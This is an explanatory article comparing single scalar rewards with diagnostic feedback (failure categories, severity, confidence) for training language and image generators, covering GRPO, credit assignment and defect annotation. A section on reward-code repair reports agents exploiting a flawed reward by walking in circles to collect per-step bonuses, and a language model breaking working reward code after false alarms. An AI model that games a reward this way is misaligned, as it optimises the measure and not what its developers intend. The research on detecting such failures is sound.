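# Diagnostic feedback for training generative models: naming failures and reporting uncertainty instead of giving one score

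## How generative models are trained on scores, and what diagnostic feedback adds

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other media after training on a very large collection of existing ones. The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. Image models learn to turn random noise into pictures that fit a caption. Neither skill is the same as doing what a user asks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model. The model completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, but then added text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a string of calendar facts.

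Developers close this gap in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce examples of good answers, which somebody has to supply, using the same next-token objective as before. Reinforcement learning needs only a judgement of the model's own outputs. The model in training, here called the generator, produces several outputs for a prompt. An evaluator, which may be a person, a program or another model, gives each output a single number, the scalar reward. Training then updates the generator's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new outputs.

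A single score ranks an output but doesn't show what is wrong with it. Diagnostic feedback identifies what failed, and may also include where, why, how badly, and how certain that judgment is.

### Where the scores come from

People cannot rate every output of a long training run, so developers often train a reward model to stand in for them. Annotators look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns one number per output, and it is trained to score the preferred output higher. Lambert gives the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the predicted probability that a person prefers an output with score a to one with score b is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). An output that scores one point higher has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

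This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another output's reward. The formula also omits the annotator's reason for choosing. If one person rejects an answer for a wrong date and another rejects one for a rude tone, the reward model receives both rejections as the same kind of data point.

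Some tasks can be checked automatically. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, list the usual methods: comparing final answers for mathematics, running tests for code, and parsing output that must follow a fixed format. A unit test calls a piece of code with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. The reward is then usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that a reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it learned from, so training against one commonly includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A rule-based check does not lose accuracy as the model drifts, so they drop the penalty.

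### Comparing outputs within a group

A raw reward does not yet determine an update. If a generator scores 1 on nearly every attempt at an easy problem, another 1 is no news. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better an output did than a baseline. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which does without the critic and takes the baseline from the scores of several outputs for the same prompt. In its simplest form:

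advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

Suppose a language model answers a math problem four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their mean, 0.25, gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The update raises the probability of every token in the first answer, with weight 0.75, and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, with weight 0.25.

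If all four answers are wrong, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the generator learns nothing from the prompt. It also learns nothing if all four are right. Bay and Yearick calculated that, at the usual group size of eight, 44% of groups would be all wrong or all right on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. The share is higher on hard problems. A generator that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

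The original GRPO formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues removed this step because it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In a group of eight with seven right answers, the one wrong answer has an advantage of −0.875 without the division and about −2.65 with it, while the answers in an evenly split group go only from ±0.5 to ±1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, concludes that the division gives the most influence to prompts whose answers are almost all right or almost all wrong. That is true of the odd answer out, but not of the prompt as a whole. Bay and Yearick prove that an evenly split group has the strongest effect on training with or without the division, although the division narrows the difference. In their small simulated training run, the hardest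 prompts improved with the division and stalled without it. The form without the division is easier to reason about, and Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use it in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* when they compare GRPO with training on richer feedback.

### Credit assignment

Every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If a page of algebra is correct except for one dropped minus sign, the correct lines get −0.25 along with the faulty one. Working out which parts of an output caused its success or failure is called credit assignment. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) attribute this problem to sparse rewards, since the reward is zero at every token except the last.

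Uniform credit works better than it sounds. Bay and Yearick prove that the combined update for a prompt points from the average wrong answer towards the average right one, so whatever the right and wrong answers share tends to cancel. Over many groups, a bad step that appears mainly in wrong answers becomes less likely, even though no single group identifies it. This requires a lot of sampling, and more for longer outputs. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) calls the method a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Agents that use tools over dozens of turns can exceed 100,000 tokens, and if a wrong call at the third turn makes the run fail, all the correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the call itself.

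### Image generators

Most image generators refine the whole picture in steps, whereas text generators build their output from left to right. In diffusion training, the developer mixes a real image with random noise in varying proportions, and the model learns to predict the difference between the noisy version and the clean one. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) describes flow matching, the variant behind many recent systems. The mixture is (1 − t) parts image and t parts noise, and the model learns the direction that leads from one to the other. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and removes noise in steps until t = 0, guided by the prompt.

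Reinforcement learning needed a sequence of choices whose probabilities an update could raise or lower. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) recounts that an early method called DDPO treated each denoising step as one of these choices, and that Flow-GRPO later extended group comparison to flow-matching models. Flow-GRPO adds a little randomness to each step, so that one prompt yields a group of different images. An evaluator scores the finished images, and every denoising step of an image receives that image's advantage.

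So the same credit problem arises across steps instead of tokens. Early steps settle composition and layout, because only coarse structure stands out from heavy noise, and late steps settle texture and fine detail. Savani and colleagues predicted the finished image from each intermediate state and scored the predictions. The largest changes in score came early, and the scores often dipped and then recovered, so a good final score also rewards steps that made the image worse.

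### One image under five kinds of feedback

Suppose an image generator is given the prompt "two cats on a red sofa" and draws three cats, the middle one with a malformed paw. The table lists five kinds of feedback on this image, with invented numbers.

| Kind of feedback | What the evaluator returns |
|---|---|
| Score | 0.55 |
| Scores by dimension | Visual quality 7/10; match to the prompt 4/10 |
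| Labelled regions | Box around the right-hand cat: wrong count. Box around the middle cat's front paw: malformed anatomy |
| Written critique | The prompt asks for two cats and the image shows three. The toes on the middle cat's left front paw merge into one another. |
| Critique with stated confidence | There are three cats instead of two (97% confident). The middle cat's left front paw looks malformed (60% confident, because its tail covers part of it). |

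A blurred picture of two cats could also score 0.55. Scores for text are ambiguous in the same way. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) imagine critiques of two responses, one "redundant but correct" and the other compact but full of typos, and observe that both critiques may be reduced to a reward of 0.8.

Scoring each dimension separately does distinguish the two faults in the cat picture, because one is a mismatch with the prompt and the other would be a fault under any prompt. *VIEScore2* (2026), an automatic image evaluator, can give one score out of ten for perceptual quality and another for consistency with the prompt. *ImagenWorld* (2026) had human raters score images from 1 to 5 on four criteria and then tag the objects at fault. But a score of 4/10 for consistency doesn't identify the error, which could be the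 wrong number of cats or a blue sofa.

Labelled regions show where a defect is and what type it is. *ImageDoctor* (2025) produces heatmaps of the suspect areas alongside its scores, and *VIEScore2* can mark cells of a grid. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a box for each defect. They sort defects into misalignments, where the image contradicts the prompt, and artifacts, such as fused fingers, which are wrong whatever the prompt was. Their annotation guide gives three cats for a prompt that asked for two as an example of a misalignment. Of the 30,096 images they collected from four recent generators, about 23% had both kinds of defect and only 25% had neither. A box suits a malformed paw, which has a definite location, better than a surplus cat, because removing any of the three cats would correct the count and the annotator's choice of which one to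 box is arbitrary.

A written critique can express the relation that the box misses. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders training methods by how much of the evaluator's language is used in the update, from full critiques to a single number. In software, for example, a failed unit test may reach the generator as a 0 or as a message that line 73 divided by zero on a particular input. Hübotter and colleagues point out that many training environments already produce such messages, but the usual methods learn only from the 0.

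Stated confidence is the rarest addition. Zhang and colleagues' box format has fields for location, type, reason and importance, but none for how sure the evaluator is. People often express doubt in words, as in Luo and colleagues' example "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", which is hard to convert into a number. A model can give its confidence as a percentage, but it may be wrong about its own reliability. Each addition also takes work to produce, and for some tasks the plain score is enough.

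### Severity, confidence and cause

Severity is how much a failure matters if present. Zhang and colleagues grade it from 1 to 100, first by how easily a viewer would notice the defect, then by whether it changes the meaning, how much area it covers and whether it is on the main subject. Scores of 70 to 89 count as major and 15 to 39 as minor. The third cat might get 80 and the paw 30.

Confidence is how likely the evaluator thinks it is that the failure is present, and it varies independently of severity. A fused toe can be obvious but trivial. A dark shape behind the sofa might be a third cat, which would be a serious failure, or it might be a cushion. Multiplying severity by confidence hides this difference. A failure of severity 80 at 30% confidence comes to 24, the same as a certain failure of severity 24, but the uncertain one calls for another look at the image and the certain one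 for a small penalty. Reward model scores are ambiguous in a similar way. When two outputs get nearly equal scores, they may be equally good, or the reward model may have no basis for telling them apart.

The cause of a failure is the hardest information to get, and feedback that is said to explain "why" often leaves it out. In the format of Zhang and colleagues, the reason attached to each box is visible evidence, such as "left hand has six fingers". This explains why the region counts as defective, but not why the generator drew it that way. The third cat might come from training captions that rarely gave exact numbers, a layout that was fixed too early in denoising, or a reward model that gave higher scores to fuller pictures. The evidence in the image is the same in each case, but the remedies are very different.

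A choice that gets credit for a result also has to be tested before it can be called a cause. Zhang's survey says the test requires returning to the exact state before the choice, making a different choice, continuing under the same conditions, and comparing the average results. Records of past runs cannot always replace this test. Suppose an agent calls a tool only when some unrecorded condition holds, and succeeds every time whether or not it calls the tool. The log is then equally consistent with the tool raising the success rate by half and lowering it by half. The judgements of critics and model evaluators remain proxies until someone checks them against such an intervention. For the cat picture, the test would mean going back to a half-denoised image, changing one thing, and seeing whether the third cat still appears.

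## When a diagnosis is worth more than a score

The usual argument for diagnostic feedback is that a score leaves out information. Suppose Luo and colleagues' two responses, one redundant and one full of typos, both get 0.8 in a group whose mean reward is 0.6. The update then makes the redundancy and the typos more likely, along with whatever each response did well. Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a number, but developers typically discard the reasoning and train on the number alone.

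### How much a score leaves out

Information theory measures this loss in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a predictable answer carries less. If a generator succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a 5% success rate, a pass/fail result carries about 0.29 bits on average, because nearly every result is the expected failure. If the evaluator also names each failure, choosing among eight equally likely categories, each name carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Since 95% of outputs fail, the names add about 2.85 bits per output, making the full feedback about eleven times as informative as the pass/fail result alone. This advantage shrinks as the generator improves. At 50% success, the pass/fail result carries 1 bit and the names add 1.5, and at 95% success, the result carries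 0.29 bits and the names add 0.15.

The name of a failure category carries the most information when all eight categories are equally likely and the evaluator makes no mistakes. If one category accounts for 90% of failures and the other seven share the rest equally, a name carries only 0.75 bits. If the categories are equally common but the evaluator picks the right one 60% of the time and otherwise guesses among the other seven, a name carries about 0.9 bits.

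A finer score doesn't solve the problem. A score with eight equally common levels also carries 3 bits, but training uses the number only as an amount. If a developer assigned 0.3 to wrong object counts and 0.4 to malformed anatomy, the algorithm would treat malformed anatomy as the better result. Scoring every step has a similar limit. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* notes that per-step scores help with credit assignment but still leave out what went wrong and how to fix it.

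### Whether the learner can use it

The extra information in a diagnosis helps only if something in the training process can act on it. Stanford AI Lab gives an example from drug design, where one candidate molecule gets a reward of 5.037 and another gets 4.236. The higher-scoring molecule binds more weakly to the target protein, and a breakdown of its properties suggests this is because it has no basic amine, the chemical group through which the other molecule attaches to the protein. A chemist can try adding one, and so can a language model that edits candidates in response to comments, as in the lab's method, Feedback Descent.

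GRPO has no such editor, so a critique has no effect until another step converts it into a reward, a training example or a target for the model to match. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about agents, which do not improve from feedback they cannot map to an available action.

Whether a diagnosis is worthwhile also depends on how much extra work it takes to produce. Stanford AI Lab argues that the extra work is small, because a research agent may run for 5 to 30 minutes per task and the evaluator has already worked out what went wrong. That is reasonable for an expert reviewer or a model that reasons before scoring. It is less convincing for a rater who picks the better of two images at a glance, or for a program that only compares final answers, since neither has a diagnosis to write down.

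### A theory of learning from language feedback

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out how much a learner can gain from text. In their model, the learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives text about it. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The text and the reward both depend on a hidden description of the task, called a hypothesis. In film recommendation, the hypothesis might be that the user enjoys fantasy films made in this century. The learner starts with many candidate hypotheses and rules out those that the text contradicts.

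The guarantees depend on three assumptions, and the true hypothesis must also be among the candidates.

- The learner can work out what reward each action would earn if a given hypothesis were true.
- The learner can check whether a piece of feedback is consistent with a hypothesis. Like a unit test, this check can rule a hypothesis out but cannot prove it.
- The feedback is unbiased, which means that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other. Random mistakes are compatible with this, but an evaluator that regularly blames the wrong cause may not be.

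Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after the learner has seen feedback on all the earlier ones. Their main example is a hidden solution of L steps with S options at each step, like a combination lock with L dials of S digits each. The last column applies their formulas to a lock with five dials of ten digits each, ignoring constant factors.

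| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows as | Five steps, ten options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

A learner trying to open a combination lock may have to try every combination if it is told only whether each attempt passes or fails. If it is also told the first wrong position, it can solve one dial at a time, with up to ten tries each. Knowing where the error is provides most of the saving, even without a correction.

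The general result is more modest. If the feedback lets the learner tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, then learning from it is no harder, as measured by this dimension, than learning from the rewards themselves. It may not be any easier, either. Xu and colleagues describe a game in which the learner guesses a coin toss and reads "match" or "miss", which gives it the same information as a reward of 1 or 0. A comment that the coin seems to favour tails would give it more information. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite and the learner makes no progress.

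The paper also gives an algorithm, HELiX, and bounds its regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. Over T rounds, the regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, with a further factor for the size of the hypothesis space. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero. However, a large dimension does not prove that a problem is hard. If the feedback names the best action and the rewards are otherwise arbitrary, the dimension is infinite, yet HELiX finishes after one step.

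The theory covers a model that learns from feedback in its prompt, and the experiments had Claude Sonnet 3.5 play Battleship and Minesweeper. Neither involves changing the model's parameters. HELiX earned more reward than an agent that reasoned once and then acted, although both could read the same kind of feedback. HELiX also sampled several hypotheses and scored actions under each, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation.

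A learner can also misread accurate feedback. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method that tests each constraint extracted from the text before adopting it. On a recommendation task with at most 20 evaluated outputs, the method succeeded 73% of the time, against 42% for the best prompting baseline. It also coped better with deliberately corrupted extractions than a method that accepted each one directly, as long as its test for false constraints was reliable.

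### An experiment in repairing reward code

The theory assumes that the learner can use a diagnosis. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a real language model uses one. They trained small agents in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. In DoorKey-8x8, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environment gives a reward only at the end, and an agent trained on that reward alone succeeded 2.3% of the time in DoorKey-8x8 and 11.7% of the time in a second task, KeyCorridor.

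Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, wrote Python functions that added intermediate rewards, such as a bonus for picking up a key. These functions often failed. One gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles collecting rewards and succeeded about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. Their other failure categories are misunderstanding the environment's interface and bonuses too weak to guide the agent.

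To repair a function, they trained an agent on it for 500 episodes, ran automatic checks on the results, and asked the language model for a revision. After at most three rounds, they trained a new agent for 3,000 episodes and measured its success over the last 100. They varied what the language model received between rounds. With full diagnosis, it got the numerical results, a fixed list of common failures and any warnings from the checks. A second version left out the warnings, and a third left out the list as well. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of success over ten runs.

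| Feedback to the language model | DoorKey-8x8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Full diagnosis | 97.6% ± 3.0 | 86.7% ± 28.5 |
| Failure vocabulary and numbers | 87.6% ± 30.6 | 70.7% ± 42.9 |
| Numbers only | 68.6% ± 38.9 | 11.5% ± 10.1 |

Full diagnosis beat numbers alone by 29 points on DoorKey-8x8 (95% confidence interval 8 to 54) and by 75 points on KeyCorridor (56 to 91). Extra training does not explain these gains. When Wang and colleagues gave the unrepaired functions the same total number of episodes, success rates were 57.9% and 54.8%.

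It is much less clear that diagnosing the particular failure caused the improvement. Full diagnosis scored 10 points higher than vocabulary on DoorKey-8x8 (−2 to 30) and 16 points higher on KeyCorridor (−14 to 47), but both intervals include zero. One DoorKey-8x8 run, in which the vocabulary version scored 1% and full diagnosis scored 100%, accounts for 9.9 of the 10 points. The interval for the gap between vocabulary and numbers also includes zero on DoorKey-8x8 (19 points, −11 to 48), but not on KeyCorridor (59 points, 32 to 84).

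The list of failures was the same in every run, so by the earlier calculation it gave no information about which failure had occurred. It still recovered about two-thirds of the gain on one task and four-fifths on the other. One explanation is that the language model could diagnose the code itself with the list of failures to check for. Another is that the list contained more than names. It also advised against bonuses for every step and specified which action number means "turn left" and which means "forward", so a model without the list lacked a fact about the environment as well as the names of failures.

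#### The same instructions from the start

Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter comparison in which they gave the language model a complete description of the interface and the same advice about failures before its first attempt. The repaired version started from the same initial function and training seed as the unrepaired one, so that only the repair differed.

| Language model | Task | First attempt | After repair | Difference in points (95% interval) |
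|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8x8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8x8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8x8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

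None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five are positive, so a modest benefit remains possible, but ten runs per row are too few to establish it. The better instructions seem to have helped Haiku before any repair. Its first attempts scored about 21 points higher on each task than in the original experiment, where they averaged 58.3% and 31.2%.

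A wider search was also competitive with diagnostic repair. Using the same number of model calls and training episodes, Wang and colleagues had Haiku write two functions, kept the better one, and asked for two revisions based on numerical feedback without triggered warnings. This reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8x8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnostic repair, though the results don't establish that either difference is real.

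#### False alarms

One check warned of reward hacking whenever the mean reward exceeded 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that false alarms had led the language model to break working code. The test is too noisy to show this by itself, since removing a different check, which could never trigger in a 500-episode trial, lowered success from 71% to 18%.

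The simulated running and hopping tasks provide better evidence. They have no success criterion, so the recorded success rate was always zero while the mean reward was around 2,000. The warning appeared in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, agents trained on the repaired reward functions reached an average return of 525, while an agent trained for equally long on the environment's own reward reached 882.

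Better reward code also could not have improved results much on the hopping task. Wang and colleagues estimate that the choice of reward function accounted for 96% of the variation in results on DoorKey-8x8 but only 7% on the hopping task, though the hopping estimate is very uncertain. The hopping agent mainly needed longer training, which a diagnosis of its reward function could not provide.

This experiment kept the language model's parameters fixed, and the agents learned from numerical rewards as usual. It shows that failure descriptions can help a model rewrite code, but it did not test whether they help a weight update change a generator's behaviour. Wang and colleagues also say that their results do not establish anything about training on human preferences.

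### Why goals need a common scale

A list of faults does not determine which of two outputs is better. If a prompt asks for two cats, one picture may show two cats, one with a malformed paw, while another shows three perfect cats. To train a model to favour one kind of picture over the other, somebody has to decide how much a malformed paw matters compared with an extra cat, and a score includes that decision. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that reward maximisation is sufficient for intelligence in general, and that a single number "can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

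Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what this requires. Preferences have to satisfy the four classical conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
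- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four conditions hold, there is a single numerical utility whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about how preferences carry over time, for rewards that arrive step by step and depend only on the latest step. The first four are enough for a generator that gets one score per finished output.

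Some reasonable goals break these conditions. For example, a developer violates continuity by refusing to accept any risk of a fabricated drug dose, however small, in return for better prose. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, give such strict priorities as an example of what one number cannot represent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds goals that cannot be compared. Someone may have no preference between justice and mercy without finding them equally good, but a score can represent a lack of preference only as equality.

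Vamplew and colleagues also object to weighted sums. Suppose three answers score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for accuracy and brevity. Under any weighting, one of the first two gets at least 5 and the balanced answer gets 4, so the balanced answer never wins. This objection applies to adding the scores, not to every way of combining them into one number. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, the balanced answer would win.

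A single score can often handle strict priorities in practice too. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains search agents, adds 0.25 times a retrieval score to the score for the final answer, with both scores between 0 and 1. A fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one, which can reach at most 0.25. But a partly correct answer can still outrank a better one. An answer that scores 0.5 with perfect retrieval totals 0.75, while one that scores 0.6 with no retrieval progress totals only 0.6.

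Separate scores have a practical advantage that does not depend on the theorem. Developers often get the weights wrong or change their minds, and Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent trained with separate objectives can adapt to new priorities quickly. The separate scores also help explain a bad decision afterwards. Yet their proposed agent still uses a utility function to choose between trade-offs. Diagnosis lets developers set a common scale later and revise it more easily, but an update that trades one goal against another still needs one. Luo and colleagues point out that even a shared scale can bias training when one model trains on several kinds of task, because positive feedback is easier to get on simple mathematics than on hard programming.

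The dispute is mostly about what a number can express, but *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that this is only one question about how to write down a goal. Another is how quickly a learner can find good behaviour. The combination lock's reward, 1 when it opens, expresses the goal adequately, but a learner can still take 100,000 attempts to open it.

### What reward-based updates guarantee

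Another benefit of reward-based training is that its update is unbiased, meaning that on average it points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. This holds if each output comes from the current generator and the update multiplies the output's advantage by the direction that makes that output more likely. Subtracting the group mean preserves the average direction and only shrinks the step slightly, though dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction. Individual updates may credit the wrong tokens, but these errors cancel over many samples.

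An update based on a critique has no such guarantee by default. If the evaluator consistently marks the wrong sentence as the error, more samples reinforce the mistake. As *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, self-distillation methods such as SDPO, by Hübotter and colleagues, give each token its own advantage, but the quality of those advantages depends on the feedback placed in the model's context. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), which introduces RLTF, derives an unbiased update from answers written with access to feedback, but this requires a particular correction, and most alternatives to that correction make the update biased.

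The guarantee covers only the reward the evaluator measures, and the agent that walked in circles was maximising its reward correctly. The guarantee is also of little use on very hard prompts, where nearly every group contains only wrong answers and the update is zero. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) raises this problem when it considers using reward gradients to improve a model that reads feedback, because training would again depend on rare successes.

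### When a plain score is enough

A plain score is a good choice when it measures the actual goal and the generator already succeeds fairly often. At a 20% success rate, 83% of groups of eight outputs contain both successes and failures, compared with about a third at 5%, where a diagnosis is more useful. A score also suits short outputs, because credit assignment is easier.

The goals should also be settled before developers rely on a single score. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a game such as Go may have one clear objective. When there are several objectives, a single score is enough if the developers agree on the trade-offs and do not expect to change them soon. If they disagree about whether a wrong count is worse than a malformed paw, separate scores at least keep the disagreement visible.

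Diagnosing each output brings little benefit for the effort if nearly all failures are of one known type, if no later step can use the category names, or if the main limit on performance is something other than the named fault. The reward-code experiment suggests trying general advice about common failures first, and comparing any diagnostic method with a wider search that uses the same resources.

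The evaluator's reliability also matters. A test suite may be almost perfect at detecting that a program fails but useless for locating the bug. If a language model guesses the location and is usually wrong, the developer should train only on the test result.

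## Defining failure categories and building an evaluator that reports them

Before a developer can train a model on diagnostic feedback, someone has to decide which failures to look for and build an evaluator that detects them. The list of failures comes first because it determines what annotators record, and an evaluator trained on their annotations can hardly report a distinction they never made.

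### Choosing the categories

A good way to draft the list is to collect a few hundred of the generator's outputs, have several people describe in their own words what is wrong with each one, and group the descriptions. This keeps out failures that the generator no longer makes. Most of the work is merging, because people describe the same problem in many ways. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write evaluation criteria for about 32,000 pairs of images. They merged criteria titled "Anatomical Integrity", "Anatomical Correctness" and "Anatomical Coherence" into one group, and ended up with twelve groups.

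For each candidate category, the developer should ask what they would do differently if that failure turned out to be common. The table gives invented examples.

| Candidate category | Response if it were common | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of objects | Add training images whose captions give exact numbers | Keep |
| Fused fingers; extra fingers | Add more images of hands, in both cases | Merge |
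| Unsupported claim in a summary | If the source contradicts the claim, train on careful reading; if the source is silent, reward leaving the claim out | Split |
| Looks unprofessional | Nothing that follows from the label | Replace with what the annotator saw |

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the five rating dimensions of an earlier video evaluator to three. It dropped the amount of motion because that depends mostly on the prompt. A video of a sleeping cat, for example, is not faulty for being still. It also merged consistency over time into visual quality, so a flickering video and a blurred one lose points on the same scale. Annotators could still record the difference in a short comment, such as "Low resolution, brightness is unstable".

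The list also needs an "other" label, or annotators will force unforeseen failures into the nearest category. If "other" grows large, somebody should read a sample of it. When Kan and colleagues sorted their prompts by composition, 26% were "other" and 15% were close-ups, the most common named composition. Some of the "other" prompts may not ask for any particular composition, and those would need their own label.

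Zhang and colleagues, whose box format appeared earlier, use only two main types of defect, misalignments and artifacts. Their guidelines divide misalignments into missing objects, extra objects, and wrong attributes, spatial relations, actions or styles. Artifacts include distorted anatomy, warped geometry, abnormal textures, broken edges, garbled text and inconsistent lighting. The guidelines do not count deliberate distortion, as in a cubist portrait, as a defect.

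The main split is useful because an evaluator needs the prompt to find a misalignment but not to find an artifact. The subtypes, however, can overlap. If the prompt asks for two cats, a third is both an extra object and a wrong count, which the guidelines list under attributes. Annotators avoid this problem by labelling only the main type and describing the rest in words. This makes labelling faster, but a developer who wants to know how many failures are wrong counts has to work that out from the descriptions.

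Under the guidelines, annotators should draw one box per concrete defect and must not use descriptions such as "looks wrong". They draw separate boxes for two independent problems in the same area, but may use one box for several small flaws that belong to the same failure. Because sharing a box is optional, one annotator can draw a single box around a malformed hand where another draws five around its fingers.

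### From heatmaps to boxes

The earlier *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024) marked defects with points. Its dataset, RichHF-18K, contains detailed feedback on about 18,000 generated images. For each image, three annotators clicked on places that looked implausible or contradicted the prompt, marked the words of the prompt that the image got wrong, and gave four scores from 1 to 5. Each click represented a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height, and averaging the three annotators' discs produced a heatmap. A word counted as wrong if a majority of the annotators marked it.

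Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict this feedback. On images with defects, its heatmaps correlated with the human ones at 0.56 for implausible regions, but only 0.21 for regions that contradicted the prompt. The model found 34% of the prompt words that people had marked, and 61% of the words it flagged were correct. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.44.

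They suspect that noisy labels were part of the problem, because it is unclear how to mark something that is missing. If the prompt asks for a man in a hat and the man has no hat, one annotator may click on his head and another may click nowhere. Marking the word "hat" in the prompt avoids the question of location. Zhang and colleagues have no separate field for such words, but the written reason can give the same information, for example "hat mentioned in prompt is absent".

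Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for replacing heatmaps with boxes. First, a heatmap marks a defect with a disc of preset size, which does not match the defect's extent. Second, a heatmap has no place to attach a type, reason or severity to each failure, so two defects close together can blur into one bright patch. Third, the evaluator is usually a vision-language model, which reads images and text but writes only text. It can write a box as four numbers, but it usually needs an extra component to produce a heatmap.

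However, boxes don't show how much annotators disagreed, because a box is either there or not. In an averaged heatmap, a spot that only one of three annotators marked is dimmer than one that all three marked.

### Measuring agreement

Zhang and colleagues collected 30,096 images in a dataset called SDG-30K, short for structured defect grounding. The 112 annotators spent about 1,085 hours on it, or a little over two minutes per image. They went over each image twice, the second time to look for missed defects, and two rounds of review then settled disagreements. To measure agreement, 16 new annotators re-annotated the 1,151 test images.

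Comparing two sets of boxes requires a rule for when two boxes count as the same. The standard measure is intersection over union, the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Zhang and colleagues pair up boxes of the same type and count a pair as a match if its overlap reaches a threshold. The score, BoxF1, is

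2 × matches / (boxes in the first set + boxes in the second set).

If one person draws three boxes, another draws four, and one pair matches, BoxF1 is 2/7, or about 0.29. The re-annotators scored almost exactly that for artifacts at a threshold of 0.5.

| Agreement between the original annotations and the re-annotators | Artifacts | Misalignments |
|---|---|---|
| Location, overlap of at least 0.5 (BoxF1) | 0.278 | 0.409 |
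| Location, overlap of at least 0.1 (BoxF1) | 0.462 | 0.563 |
| Whether the image has any such defect (F1) | 0.792 | 0.712 |
| Share of images without such a defect that the re-annotators also left unmarked | 77.4% | 81.8% |

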